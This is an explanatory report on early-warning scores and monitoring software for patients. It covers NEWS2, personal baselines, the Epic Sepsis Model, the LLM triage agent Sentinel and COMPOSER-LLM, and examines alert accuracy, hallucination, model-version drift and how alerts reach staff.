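| Consciousness | | | | alert | | | newly confused, responds only to voice or pain, or unresponsive |
| Temperature (°C) | ≤35 | | 35.1–36 | 36.1–38 | 38.1–39 | ≥39.1 | |

Staff use only one of the two oxygen scales for each patient. Scale 2 is for people whose lungs cannot clear carbon dioxide properly. Their oxygen levels are usually low, and too much supplemental oxygen can harm them.

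For example, a patient who is alert (0 points) and on room air (0) breathes 22 times a minute (2). Her blood oxygen is 94% (1), her systolic pressure is 105 (1), her pulse is 112 (2) and her temperature is 38.5 °C (1), for a total of 7.

Under the Royal College of Physicians' *NEWS thresholds and triggers* (2017), ward staff handle a total of 0 to 4 themselves. A total of 5 or 6 calls for an urgent response, and 7 or more calls for an urgent or emergency response from a team that includes people with critical care skills. A single reading worth 3 points also calls for an urgent review, however low the total. This patient has no such reading, so a bot that checked each reading separately against its 3-point level would not have raised an alert for her.

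The total also determines how soon staff should check the patient again. The Royal College of Physicians' *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017) recommends a check at least every 12 hours for a total of 0, every four to six hours for 1 to 4, and every hour for 5 or 6. At 7 or more, staff should monitor the patient's vital signs continuously.

Small errors can change the total when a reading is near a boundary. If the patient's pulse had been 110 instead of 112, her total would have been 6. The same would happen if a pulse oximeter read two percentage points too high, an error that is more common in people with dark skin. Missing measurements distort the total more. A wristband that measures only pulse and oxygen gives no breathing rate, blood pressure or temperature, and software that counts the gaps as zero would score this patient at 3, which is too low to call for an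 urgent response.

NEWS2 is also difficult to automate fully because a clinician has to choose the oxygen scale at the time of scoring. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* gives this as its reason for comparing eCART, an American warning score, with the original NEWS rather than NEWS2.

In *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024) checked what followed high scores in seven Connecticut and Rhode Island hospitals. The patient described above would also score 7 on the original version of NEWS. When the total on that version was 7 or more, the patient died on the ward or moved to intensive care within 24 hours in 19% of cases. About four out of five such alerts were therefore followed by neither event, although prompt treatment may have prevented some deaths or transfers.

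### Comparing patients with themselves

NEWS2 applies the same ranges to almost everyone. A personal baseline measures how unusual a reading is for this particular patient, with a z-score:

*z* = (*x* − *m*) / *s*

Here *x* is the new reading, *m* is the average of the patient's earlier readings, and *s* is their standard deviation, roughly how far they typically fall from that average. If a woman's resting pulse averages 58 with a standard deviation of 4, a pulse of 78 gives *z* = (78 − 58) / 4 = 5. That is a very large change for her, but a pulse of 78 scores no points on NEWS2.

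This method's weakness is that the baseline shifts with the patient's readings. Suppose a bot calculates *m* and *s* from the last 30 daily readings. A man's systolic pressure starts at 130, with a standard deviation of 6, and rises by 1 every two days. After 100 days it has reached 180, which is dangerous, but his 30-day average is only about 8 lower. The climb has also spread out his recent readings, which raises *s* to about 7.4. His *z* therefore stays around 1 throughout the climb, well below the 2 or 3 at which a bot might alert.

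If he then stays at 180 for a month, the average becomes 180 and his typical *z* is 0, so the bot treats a dangerous pressure as normal. If a new drug then quickly brought him back to 130, his *z* would drop to about −8, and the bot would raise its most urgent alert even though his pressure had improved.

A fixed outer limit, such as an alert at 180 whatever the baseline, solves most of this problem. So does freezing the baseline at a period when a clinician judged the patient to be well. Scale 2 in NEWS2 is similar because it accepts low oxygen as normal only for patients a clinician has assigned to it.

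Baselines also need many readings. At the NYU Langone programme's average of two blood pressure readings a month, collecting 30 would take 15 months. *One Score Fits All?*, a review of warning scores for older emergency patients, still lists scoring based on individual data as one of the field's prospects.

### Training a model on past records

Developers of a trained model give software many thousands of old patient records, marked to show who later deteriorated, instead of writing a points table themselves. The software finds the combinations of measurements that best separate the two groups. The Epic Sepsis Model is probably the most widely used example. Epic is an American company whose electronic records many hospitals use, and sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the patient's organs.

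Besides vital signs, version 2 of the model uses age, diagnoses, laboratory results, drugs, procedures and nurses' assessments. It uses gradient boosting, which builds a long series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Every 15 minutes, the model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100. The score ranks patients by risk but is not a probability, so a score of 60 doesn't mean a 60% chance of sepsis.

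The prediction window is the time after an alert within which the predicted event must occur for the alert to count as true. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that with a four-hour window, staff would have to look at between 24 and 69 alerts, depending on the hospital, to find one true case. If sepsis at any later point in the stay counts, the range falls to between 4 and 8. But nurses can do little right away about sepsis that may not develop for days.

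The training label defines what counted as a case in the old records. Epic based the label for its first sepsis model on billing codes, which hospitals assign to get paid. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the model's critics calls this definition imprecise and not meaningful to patients. Version 2 of the model uses a research definition, Sepsis-3, which combines signs of failing organs with orders for antibiotics and cultures (laboratory tests for bacteria).

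Even reasonable definitions of sepsis give different results. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran version 2 silently on 198,494 hospital visits at Mass General Brigham and checked the same scores against three standard definitions. Sepsis occurred in 2.9%, 2.0% or 1.2% of visits, depending on the definition. With a threshold chosen separately for each definition, 11.4%, 5.9% or 6.8% of flagged visits were true cases.

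The hospital then picks an alert threshold. At a score of 9, the model in that study caught 82% of Sepsis-3 cases but flagged 21% of all visits. A higher threshold gives fewer false alerts but misses more patients. St. Luke's, a hospital network in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, sends an alert when another Epic model, the Deterioration Index, rises above 60, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *St. Luke’s Health Network uses AI tool to reduce cardiac arrests*. In the hospitals that Edelson and colleagues studied, a lower threshold of 54 picked up only 24% of the readings taken within a day of death or intensive care.

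### Why most alerts are false

Even a good model produces mostly false alerts when deterioration is rare. Consider 1,000 patient-days, on 20 of which the patient deteriorates, and a bot with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity:

| | Deteriorates | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| No alert | 4 | 882 | 886 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Over 1,000 patient-days, the bot detects 16 of the 20 deteriorations (80%) and raises false alerts on 98 of the 980 days without one (10%). Its positive predictive value is 16 out of 114, or 14%. A ward with 30 patients would get between three and four alerts a day, and about one true alert every two days.

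In general, if *p* is the share of patient-days with a deterioration,

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

Even if the bot caught all 20 deteriorations with the same specificity, only 17% of its alerts would be true. For half its alerts to be true while it caught 16, it could produce no more than 16 false alerts, which requires a specificity of 98.4%. The share of true alerts would also rise if the bot monitored sicker patients. If 100 of the 1,000 patient-days involved a deterioration, the original bot would produce 80 true alerts and 90 false ones, so 47% of its alerts would be true.

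Overall accuracy does not show any of this. The bot in the table is right on 898 of the 1,000 days, while a bot that never raised an alert would be right on 980.

The calculation also counts each patient-day once, whereas a model that runs every 15 minutes has 96 chances a day to be wrong. In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026), Tuttle, Maas and colleagues compared counting per stay with counting per hour on 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston. For the first count, they used the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis, or the highest of the whole stay if the patient never had it. By this count 14.5% of alerts were true, almost exactly the figure in the example. When they instead checked, hour by hour, whether sepsis followed within eight hours of a high score, only 4% of alerts were true. The hourly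 figure is closer to a nurse's experience of the model.

Many hospitals mute a patient's alerts for several hours after the first one. In the same preprint, an eight-hour mute made the model's hour-by-hour ranking of patients hardly better than chance, probably because an early false alert silences a later true one.

### Two versions of the Epic Sepsis Model

Most validation studies report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient who develops the condition above a randomly chosen patient who does not. A perfect model gets 1 and a coin flip gets 0.5. The measure doesn't depend on how rare the condition is, so a model for a rare condition can have a high AUROC and still produce mostly false alerts.

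*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's original sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan, after hundreds of American hospitals had already adopted it. The model's AUROC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. Two later studies broadly confirmed the low figure. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled all three studies, which covered more than 900,000 patients, and found an AUROC of 0.65.

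Epic released version 2 in 2022 and lets each hospital system retrain it on local records. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, according to the company, while more than 100 organisations still ran the original. In the largest test of version 2, Wong, Currey and colleagues followed 227,091 patient visits at four health systems and ran the original in the background for comparison.

| Study | Version | AUROC | Sensitivity at the threshold used | True alerts |
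|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues, 2021 | Original | 0.63 | 33% | 12% |
| Wong and colleagues, 2026 | Original | 0.65–0.84 | 60% | 7–14% |
| Wong and colleagues, 2026 | 2, locally tuned | 0.82–0.92 | 60% | 13–26% |
| Dutta and colleagues | 2, locally trained | 0.89 | 60% | 20% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | 2, not tuned | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |

Version 2 beat the original at all four health systems and at every threshold. But at a setting that misses 40% of cases, at least three in four of its alerts are still false.

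The 60% figure also overstates the share of sepsis cases the model caught. The model's scores are unreliable in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is already available, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases in Michigan. If the model caught 60% of the other 70%, it gave a usable warning in about 42% of all cases.

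More complex models have not always been better at predicting general deterioration. Edelson and colleagues compared six scores on 362,926 hospital stays. The trained model eCART had the highest AUROC, at 0.895, but the original NEWS, which a nurse can add up on paper, scored 0.829, higher than Epic's Deterioration Index at 0.808. At thresholds matched to a NEWS of 5 or more, eCART flagged 20% of patients and NEWS flagged 32%, but they caught nearly the same number of deteriorations. Using eCART would therefore spare nurses many false alerts. The study came partly from AgileMD, which sells eCART, so an independent replication would be useful.

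### When the hospital, the patients or the records change

A trained model learns the practices of particular hospitals as well as the signs of disease. Patel and colleagues list AUROCs from 0.54 to 0.72 for the original sepsis model at nine hospitals in a single network. Version 2 ranks patients with more consistent accuracy across hospitals, but they need very different alert thresholds. To catch 60% of cases, the hospital in Michigan had to set its alert at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could set it at 37. At Emory's setting, the Michigan hospital would have missed many more patients.

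Differences between patients explain part of this. At Emory, 72% of sepsis cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39% in Michigan, and sepsis that starts during a hospital stay is harder to predict. Dutta and colleagues saw the same pattern within one health system, where the AUROC for sepsis in the next eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care, where nearly everyone has abnormal readings. This limits the benefit of moving a bot to sicker patients, because it is worse at identifying which of them will develop sepsis. Point scores also have trouble with unusual groups. Covino, Cacciamani Fanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Early Warning Scores in Emergency Department Patients Aged 80 Years or Older*, tested five scores on 50,645 Italian patients and found that all of them separated high-risk from low-risk patients only fairly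 well.

The scores also depend on how staff record data. When a record did not mention extra oxygen, the software at Mass General Brigham assumed the patient was breathing room air. If nurses on one ward often forget to note the oxygen mask, the model will score their patients as healthier than they are. A new laboratory machine or form can have a similar effect.

Performance can also drift in the same hospital as treatments and patients change. Dutta and colleagues checked week by week and found no drift, but they covered less than six months. To notice drift, a hospital has to keep repeating the test on its own recent patients, including those who never triggered an alert.

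### When the doctor suspected it first

A model can appear to predict sepsis when it is responding to a doctor's suspicion. The doctor thinks a patient may have an infection and orders antibiotics. The model uses the recorded order as an input, and the score rises. When the patient meets the formal definition of sepsis some hours later, the evaluation counts that rise as an early warning, even though the doctor already suspected an infection.

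The original Epic model used antibiotic orders in this way. Dutta and colleagues cite a test by Kamran and colleagues that counted only the scores from before treatment began. The model's AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than chance.

Version 2 holds up much better. Wong, Currey and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or lactate, a blood test that doctors often order when they suspect sepsis. The AUROC fell by at most 0.03, and correct alerts typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the doctors' first order, depending on the health system. Dutta and colleagues found no drop under Sepsis-3 when they counted only scores from before the first culture or antibiotic order. When they counted only scores from before the first lactate order, however, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75, so some of the model's apparent ability to predict sepsis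 may still depend on doctors already suspecting it.

Clinicians' suspicion can also affect the label, because Sepsis-3 counts a patient as a case only if someone orders cultures and antibiotics. Sepsis that nobody treats therefore never counts as a miss. An alert can also prompt the orders that later make it count as correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues checked for this and found that sepsis rates stayed the same after the switch to version 2. But all four health systems had already been acting on the original model's alerts, which may have shaped the older records. The silent test at Mass General Brigham is more reassuring because no clinician saw the scores, so they could not have prompted any orders, and the model's accuracy was much the same.

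## Language-model agents that interpret a reading against the patient's record

Fixed rules and statistical models work mostly with numbers and codes. Much of what a nurse knows about a patient is in discharge letters and call notes, which a points table cannot use. A language model, which is software trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, can read such notes. It becomes an agent when developers connect it to tools that fetch parts of the record and let it choose which tool to use next.

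AnsibleHealth, a San Francisco company that monitors chronically ill people at home, built one such agent, called Sentinel. It is the triage agent in the study by Kim and colleagues, and it runs on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model.

### From a number to a level of urgency

Sentinel starts with the measurement, the patient's identity, and details such as the time of the reading. It has no memory of readings it has rated before. It has 21 tools for finding more information. Seventeen fetch parts of the patient's record, one looks up diagnostic codes, and three are general commands for reading files, searching them, and running scripts. In the study, the tools returned only data that existed when the patient took the reading.

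The agent used five tools on all 500 readings to fetch the patient's age and other basic details, diagnoses, medications, past encounters such as hospital stays, and history of vital signs. It then searched the clinical notes for 62% of readings, opened the details of phone calls for 50%, and requested a summary from other healthcare providers for 29%.

Sentinel made about 14 tool calls for a reading it rated an emergency and about 9 for one it rated harmless. Kim and colleagues interpret this as appropriate diligence. The longer searches could also have led to the emergency ratings, because a longer search through a thick record is more likely to turn up something alarming, and these patients had a median of 19 recorded conditions. The study cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

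The agent then assigns one of four levels:

| Level | Response |
|---|---|
| Emergency | Contact the patient within 60 minutes |
| Urgent | Contact the patient within 24 hours |
| Monitor | Review within 14 days |
| Not an issue | None |

Under Sentinel's instructions, the agent must not raise the level only because nobody has contacted the patient lately, a chronic disease has long been out of control, or the patient has many illnesses. It needs some evidence that the patient is acutely unstable. Under a tie-breaking rule, however, the agent should choose emergency if an immediate danger is possible but uncertain.

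The rule about recent contact may not fully work. Kim and colleagues had two language models sort the 105 readings that Sentinel rated higher than the clinicians did. The models attributed about 15 of the higher ratings to gaps in clinical contact, though some of those patients may also have had other warning signs.

Sentinel also had a time limit of 120 seconds per reading, but a quarter of the published runs took longer than 131 seconds, and one of the cases in the paper took 273. Kim and colleagues report no failed runs and do not explain why some exceeded the limit. A clinic that uses such an agent would need to know what happens to a reading when the time runs out.

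### A weight of 72.05 kg

One published case is an 87-year-old woman who took a diuretic, had swelling from fluid and became breathless when lying flat. She had been in hospital twice recently and had come home the day before the reading. Her weight was 72.05 kg, a figure that can't be interpreted on its own.

Sentinel made 12 tool calls in 85 seconds. It found that her weight had risen in about two days from a stable 66.75–68.8 kg to 72.05–72.7 kg. Her blood oxygen that day was 90%, below her usual 92–96%, and her systolic pressure was 135, up from a recent range of 89–119. The agent concluded that she was probably retaining fluid. It rated the case urgent rather than an emergency because she was exercising with a stable pulse and blood pressure, and because her weight had risen over days, not hours.

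Most of the clinicians who reviewed the same reading had rated it "not an issue". When two physicians later graded the case again, one chose urgent and the other chose emergency.

This is a good catch, but it probably didn't require a language model. The agent put the gain at 8% to 9% of her body weight, which is correct only when measured from the lowest weight in her stable range. Measured from the highest, the gain to 72.05 kg is 3.25 kg, or just under 5%. That is still more than 3 kg in two days, so the simple heart-failure rule from the first section would also have raised an alert. The agent added the supporting evidence, which would help a nurse decide how quickly to call.

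The agent's explanation also states that the patient had had no clinical contact for more than three weeks, although she had left hospital the day before. Presumably the agent counted only contacts with AnsibleHealth's own staff. The weight gain was measured between readings taken before and after her discharge, so a different scale could account for part of it, and none of the agent's 21 tools lets it ask her to weigh herself again.

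### Five runs on the same reading

Language models generate text partly at random, so an agent can rate the same reading differently on different runs. Kim and colleagues ran Sentinel five times on each of 100 readings, and it gave the same level all five times for 83 of them.

They summarise the agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

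Sentinel rated more than half of these readings "not an issue", so two runs would agree about 43% of the time by chance. Its overall kappa of 0.850 means two runs agreed about 92% of the time.

The figure for "urgent" was 0.621. If one run rated a reading urgent, a second run on the same reading would do so about 65% of the time. This estimate is rough, since only 34 of the 500 runs produced an urgent rating. The inconsistency still matters because a patient rated "monitor" instead could wait 14 days for a review rather than one day for a call.

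Kim and colleagues write that the agent was more consistent than most of the human reviewers, but their table shows that three of the six clinicians did better than the agent's 83% when they graded 20 readings repeatedly. Those three scored 85%, 90% and 95%, and the other three scored between 55% and 70%. A fixed rule would score 100% because it always grades the same reading the same way.

### Fixed rules miss fewer cases

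The second study compared Sentinel with two simpler systems on the 500 readings. The fixed system combined more than 20 limits with a cut-down version of NEWS2. The adaptive system used z-scores calculated from each patient's last 30 days. The table shows the results for the 467 readings with a majority rating. A true case is a reading that the majority rated urgent or emergency.

| | Sentinel | Fixed rules | Adaptive rules |
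|---|---|---|---|
| True cases flagged, of 104 | 92 | 102 | 19 |
| True cases missed | 12 | 2 | 85 |
| Non-cases left unflagged, of 363 | 311 | 215 | 341 |
| False alerts | 52 | 148 | 22 |

The adaptive system missed most cases because of its shifting baselines, and the fixed rules missed the fewest. A clinic that replaced the fixed rules with Sentinel would avoid 96 false alerts and miss 10 more cases in these 467 readings. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how ill the 10 patients were and how carefully nurses would read 250 alerts.

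The fixed system was also a weak baseline. It sent an urgent alert for any systolic pressure above 140, and for any weight gain of more than 1 kg in a day, even in patients without heart failure. A clinic could reduce false alerts by dropping the limits that cause the most of them, though it would probably miss a few more real problems.

Sentinel's clearest advantage is identifying the most serious readings. The fixed rules flagged all 24 emergencies but labelled them urgent, the same label they gave 226 other readings. Sentinel rated 23 of the 24 as emergencies. With so few emergencies in the test, its true sensitivity to them could plausibly be below 80%.

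It also called many other readings emergencies. The clinicians agreed with 23 of its 56 emergency ratings, or 41%. They had rated at least 23 of the other 33 readings urgent, so those patients still needed a call, but within a day rather than an hour.

### Comparison with six clinicians

Three physicians and three nurse practitioners rated the readings for the third study. All six are co-authors of the paper and list AnsibleHealth as an affiliation. They did not see Sentinel's ratings. They had unlimited time but took a median of only 7 to 28 seconds per reading, depending on the clinician. Sentinel took a median of 94.5 seconds, but it gathered its own information, while the clinicians had a prepared summary of the patient's record.

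The three clinicians who rated each reading were unanimous on only 42.8% of readings. One clinician called 0.8% of readings emergencies, and another called 16% emergencies. Sentinel's results therefore depend on how the researchers combine the ratings. If the most urgent of the three ratings counts as correct, Sentinel's sensitivity for cases needing attention within a day falls from 88.5% to 80%. Sentinel also raised an alert on 22 of the 33 readings that the researchers had excluded because no rating had a majority.

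Kim and colleagues compared Sentinel with individual clinicians using a leave-one-out analysis. They scored each clinician's ratings against those of the other two, using only readings on which the other two agreed, and scored Sentinel against the same pairs. Across all comparisons, the clinicians caught 24 of 40 emergencies and Sentinel caught 39. Some readings count more than once in these totals because they appear in several clinicians' comparisons.

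One nurse practitioner caught 20 of the 21 cases needing attention within a day and Sentinel caught 19, so the paper is wrong to say that Sentinel beat every individual clinician on this measure as well as on emergencies. The nurse practitioner, however, rated many readings too high and recognised only one of eight emergencies as such. Sentinel was better on the two measures taken together, but four of the six clinicians overtriaged less often than it did.

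Kim and colleagues also asked whether the agent might be right where it disagreed with the clinicians. Two physicians regraded the 17 readings that Sentinel had rated at least two levels above the majority. After discussion, they classed none as true overtriage, but they considered six "debatable" because they thought the majority had rated them too low and the agent too high. Before the discussion, one physician had placed 10 of the 17 below the agent's level.

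Both physicians could read the agent's full reasoning before they decided, and a confident explanation with citations may have influenced them. A fairer test would have hidden the reasoning and mixed these cases with others. Nobody regraded the 38 readings that Sentinel had rated too low, so the exercise could show that an apparent false alarm was justified, but not that a miss was more serious than first judged.

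### Two samples, two alert rates

Sentinel rated 33.2% of the 500 readings urgent or emergency, but it gave those ratings in only 10.4% of runs in the consistency study. At 1,000 readings a day, the first rate would produce 332 alerts and the second 104, so the number of staff needed to answer them would also differ.

The mix of devices explains little of this. Blood pressure readings made up 34% of the smaller sample and 46% of the larger one. Even if every alert in the smaller sample had come from a blood pressure cuff, the larger sample's mix would have raised the rate only to about 14%. The larger sample must have contained more worrying readings, or readings that were harder for the agent to dismiss.

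Its specificity probably differed as well. At the published 85.7%, the agent would flag 14.3% of readings even if no patient needed attention, which is already more than 10.4%. Chance may explain some of the difference in a sample of 100 readings. Still, a clinic cannot assume that it will see the published error rates or workload, and would have to run the agent silently on its own patients to measure them.

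### COMPOSER-LLM gives the language model a smaller job

Sentinel's language model makes the whole judgement, whereas the one in COMPOSER-LLM, a sepsis warning system built by researchers at the University of California San Diego, only reads notes. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) describes COMPOSER-LLM. It extends COMPOSER, a neural network that scores emergency patients every hour using vital signs, laboratory results and other data.

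A score above 0.75 triggers an alert without the language model, and a score below 0.5 triggers none. In between, a model called Mixtral 8x7B looks through the patient's notes for particular signs, such as fever or low urine output. It answers yes or no with a short reason, three times for each sign, and the majority answer counts. A separate calculation then ranks severe sepsis against 18 conditions that can resemble it:

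P(disease | signs) = P(disease) × P(sign 1 | disease) × P(sign 2 | disease) × … / P(signs)

A disease ranks high if it is common and often produces the signs in the notes. The system raises an alert if severe sepsis is among the five highest-ranked diseases and the model has also found a suspicion of bacterial infection.

On past records, this raised the share of true alerts from 22.6% to 52.9%, while sensitivity stayed at about 72%. In a 20-bed unit, false alarms would fall from about 1.5 every two hours to about one every six hours. When the researchers asked the language model directly whether a doubtful case was sepsis, instead of using it to find facts, sensitivity fell to 34.4% and only 35.1% of alerts were true.

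A later test on 754 live emergency visits gave similar figures, with 58.2% of alerts correct. The system ran silently, so it could not affect anyone's care, and the study measured no patient outcomes.

The published share of true alerts is probably too high, because Shashikumar and colleagues used different counting rules for patients with and without sepsis. An alert counted as correct if a patient with sepsis had severe sepsis anywhere in the top five, but it counted as false only if severe sepsis ranked first for a patient without sepsis. In use, the system would alert nurses whenever sepsis reached the top five, so they would see false alerts that this figure omits.

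Like the Epic models, the system may repeat what a doctor already suspects, and requiring a suspicion of infection in the notes makes this more likely. The researchers made predictions only for patients who had not yet received antibiotics, which helps, but a doctor can write down a suspicion well before the first dose.

### Intensive care, judged with hindsight

Outsiders have not tested Sentinel or COMPOSER-LLM in the way that exposed the flaws of the first Epic Sepsis Model. The nearest thing is *RealICU* (Shen, Shen and colleagues, 2026), an academic benchmark that gives language models real intensive-care records, including vital signs. It divides 94 stays into half-hour windows. Senior physicians who could see the whole stay labelled 930 of these windows, while the models saw only the record up to that moment.

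One task was to say whether the patient was improving, stable or deteriorating. The best system, Gemini 3.1 Pro with a purpose-built memory, was right 45.9% of the time. Random guessing would be right a third of the time, and GPT-5.4 did worse than that in all four set-ups. When Gemini was given the record of the whole stay, which the physicians had also seen, its labels matched theirs almost perfectly. Its errors evidently came from having to judge the patient's course before the outcome was known, as a monitoring bot must, rather than from a lack of medical knowledge.

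Gemini was right 29.8% of the time when it received everything recorded so far, and 40.2% of the time when software selected the five most relevant windows. This is a reason to doubt that access to the entire record is enough to improve an agent's accuracy.

The models also suggested treatments. With the purpose-built memory, GPT-5.4 suggested at least one action that the physicians endorsed in 68% of windows, compared with 48% when software selected the windows. But the share of its suggestions that the physicians had listed as dangerous rose from 23% to 47%. The model tended to recognise part of a syndrome and propose the full set of treatments before ruling out reasons against them.

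Shen and colleagues also describe anchoring, in which a model keeps an early interpretation despite later evidence. Their evidence for it is mixed, because removing the part of the memory that stores theories about the patient made one model's suggestions match the physicians' more often and another's less often. Sentinel rates each reading without access to its earlier ratings, which should prevent it from anchoring on them, but not on a mistaken note in the record.

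Sentinel agrees well with hurried clinicians, but the intensive-care results make it risky to infer from this that it can tell which patients are getting worse. The risk remains even though intensive care is a harder setting than home monitoring, Sentinel does not choose drugs, and the researchers ran each set-up only once.

### Invented facts and convincing explanations

A hallucination is a false statement that a language model presents as fact. In monitoring, the model might list a drug the patient does not take or cite a baseline that appears nowhere in the record. Some hallucinations start when the model misreads the record. In *AI-Automated Risk Operative Stratification for Severe Aortic Stenosis*, language models matched a specialist heart team's assessment of surgical risk in 90% of cases, but errors in extracting data from the records led to systematic hallucinations.

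Omissions may be more common than invented facts. *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* compared ward-round records written by physicians and by two language models, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek, for patients with acute poisoning. The models left out about 1.5 items per record, while physicians left out 0.7. Invented facts were about equally rare in all three groups. Omissions are also harder for a nurse to catch, because she can check a suspicious statement against the record, but a fluent summary gives no sign that something is missing.

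An error about a particular patient can also be hard to notice when the general reasoning is sound. In *Enhancing predictive modeling for respiratory support with LLM-driven guideline adherence*, critical care physicians reviewed 20 cases in which a model advised on breathing support. The advice followed the guidelines in 95% of cases, but the physicians agreed with it in only 65%. Three explanations contained clinically significant errors, and six lacked important information. A supervisor who checked only whether the advice followed the guidelines would have approved nearly all of it.

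Arithmetic is another weak point. *Development of an LLM pipeline exceeding physician-documented cardiovascular risk scores* found that many language models matched physicians on scores that only require adding points, but most failed on a more complex formula. NEWS2 is a simple sum, so a good model may well get it right, but ordinary code always will if the inputs are correct. Code should therefore calculate the score, and the language model should interpret the notes.

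Automated checkers can catch some of these errors. The checker in *CareGuardAI* (2026) scores medical answers for hallucination risk. In a test on 200 samples it reached an AUROC of 0.77 but was less sensitive to plausible-sounding false statements, which are also the most likely to fool a nurse. Different kinds of checks work better together. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) planted errors in the work of clinical agents. Fixed rules caught 71% of them, a majority vote of language models caught 87%, and the two combined caught 97%. A standard grader accepted all 38 runs in which the researchers had removed a laboratory check.

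Another approach limits the effects of hallucinations. *Veritas-RPM* (Misro, Sharma and Gowda, 2026) proposes labelling every value by its source: a device, the patient, the medical record or a language model's inference. An inferred value cannot silence an alert unless a person confirms it. For example, an invented note that the patient has just been exercising could not by itself silence an alert about a fast pulse.

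Interpreting a reading against the patient's record is a sensible idea, but the test by Misro and colleagues provides little evidence about how well it works. The version they tested made its decisions with fixed rules instead of a language model, so the test could not show whether a model would hallucinate. It correctly silenced 82 of 98 synthetic alarms, but all 98 were false, so a system that silenced every alarm would have scored 100%.

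### When the model underneath changes

Sentinel's results apply to Claude Opus 4.6, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know whether another model would perform as well. Developers replace language models every few months. A new version may be more capable and still classify some readings as "urgent" that the old one classified as "monitor", or the reverse.

A test outside medicine found a large shift of this kind. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), Opus 4.6 and the later Opus 5.5 reviewed scientific papers after being told that about 30% should pass. Opus 4.6 passed 92% and Opus 5.5 passed 12%. Changes to the instructions moved either model's pass rate by at most 25 percentage points, and the gap between the models stayed between 43 and 79 points. Rewording Sentinel's rules might therefore not be enough to restore its old alert rate after an update.

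The direction of the change is also hard to predict. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested language models as essay markers and found that each of five version updates made marking either stricter or more lenient. The update from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 improved the agreement score, and the next one, to 4.6, lowered it by more. The tests ran on a hosted service where the provider can change the model behind a name, so a clinic using such a service might not know that an update has happened.

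New model versions can also fail in new ways. In a small exploratory test in *IatroBench* (2026), GPT-5.2 returned nothing for 15 of 90 medical questions, and nearly all of its empty answers had used the full length allowance. A monitoring bot that treats an empty answer as "not an issue" could therefore miss an emergency. The bot should send the reading to a person instead.

AnsibleHealth could repeat much of its own comparison whenever it changes the model, because it already has the clinicians' ratings. Running Sentinel on all 500 readings cost $172.36.

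## How an alert leads to care, and whether patients do better

When Sentinel rates a reading urgent, it sends a request for somebody to contact the patient within a day. The patient benefits only if a person receives that request, reaches her and, if necessary, changes her treatment. Most studies of monitoring bots don't follow what happens after the alert. The trials that did gave mixed results, and the quality of the response may be part of the reason.

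### From alert to treatment

If the software raises an alert for the heart-failure patient whose weight rose from 71.0 to 74.2 kg, a well-run service sends it to one named nurse who is on duty. An alert in a shared inbox can sit there while each nurse assumes another has dealt with it, and nobody sees an alert sent to a nurse who has gone home.

The nurse acknowledges the alert to show that she has taken charge of it. If she doesn't do so within a set time, the software passes it to a second person, and then to someone more senior. If opening the message counts as acknowledgement, a nurse who opens it and then hurries off to another patient stops the alert from reaching anyone else. It is safer to keep the timer running until she records what she did.

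The nurse then phones the patient, who may be out. If the patient is breathless and needs more of her diuretic, the nurse may have to find a doctor to prescribe it. The patient still has to get the new dose and take it.

Each of these steps loses some patients. Suppose the alert must be delivered and acknowledged, staff must reach the patient and decide on treatment, and the patient must follow it. If each of these five steps succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others, all five succeed in 77% of cases (0.95⁵). With a bot that flags 88% of true cases, about 68% of the patients who need treatment get it. A bot that never missed a case would raise that to 77%, while keeping the same bot and making each step 99% reliable would raise it to 84%. The 95% is invented, but the calculation shows why a clinic may gain more from fixing its phone rota than from buying a better model.

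Some hospitals send alerts to more than one place. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that at St. Luke's, a high score goes to a remote centre where one nurse watches three screens covering all patients, and some alerts also go straight to the ward or the rapid response team. One ward nurse had noticed a patient's fast pulse and was about to open the chart when a critical care doctor arrived in response to an alert about falling oxygen. Alerting several people is fast, but the hospital still has to decide which of them must respond.

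### Two years of heart alerts that nobody saw

From July 2022 to July 2024, a Philips heart-monitoring service in the United States failed to send some events to its technicians for review. Patients wear a recorder outside hospital, software picks out suspicious stretches of the heart's electrical signal, and a technician checks them and notifies the doctor if necessary. The FDA's *Outpatient Telemetry Correction* confirms that some of the missed events met the criteria for notifying the doctor. The missed events included pauses in the heartbeat and episodes of ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that can be fatal. The FDA knows of 109 reported injuries and two reported deaths related to the fault, and it gave the recall its most serious classification.

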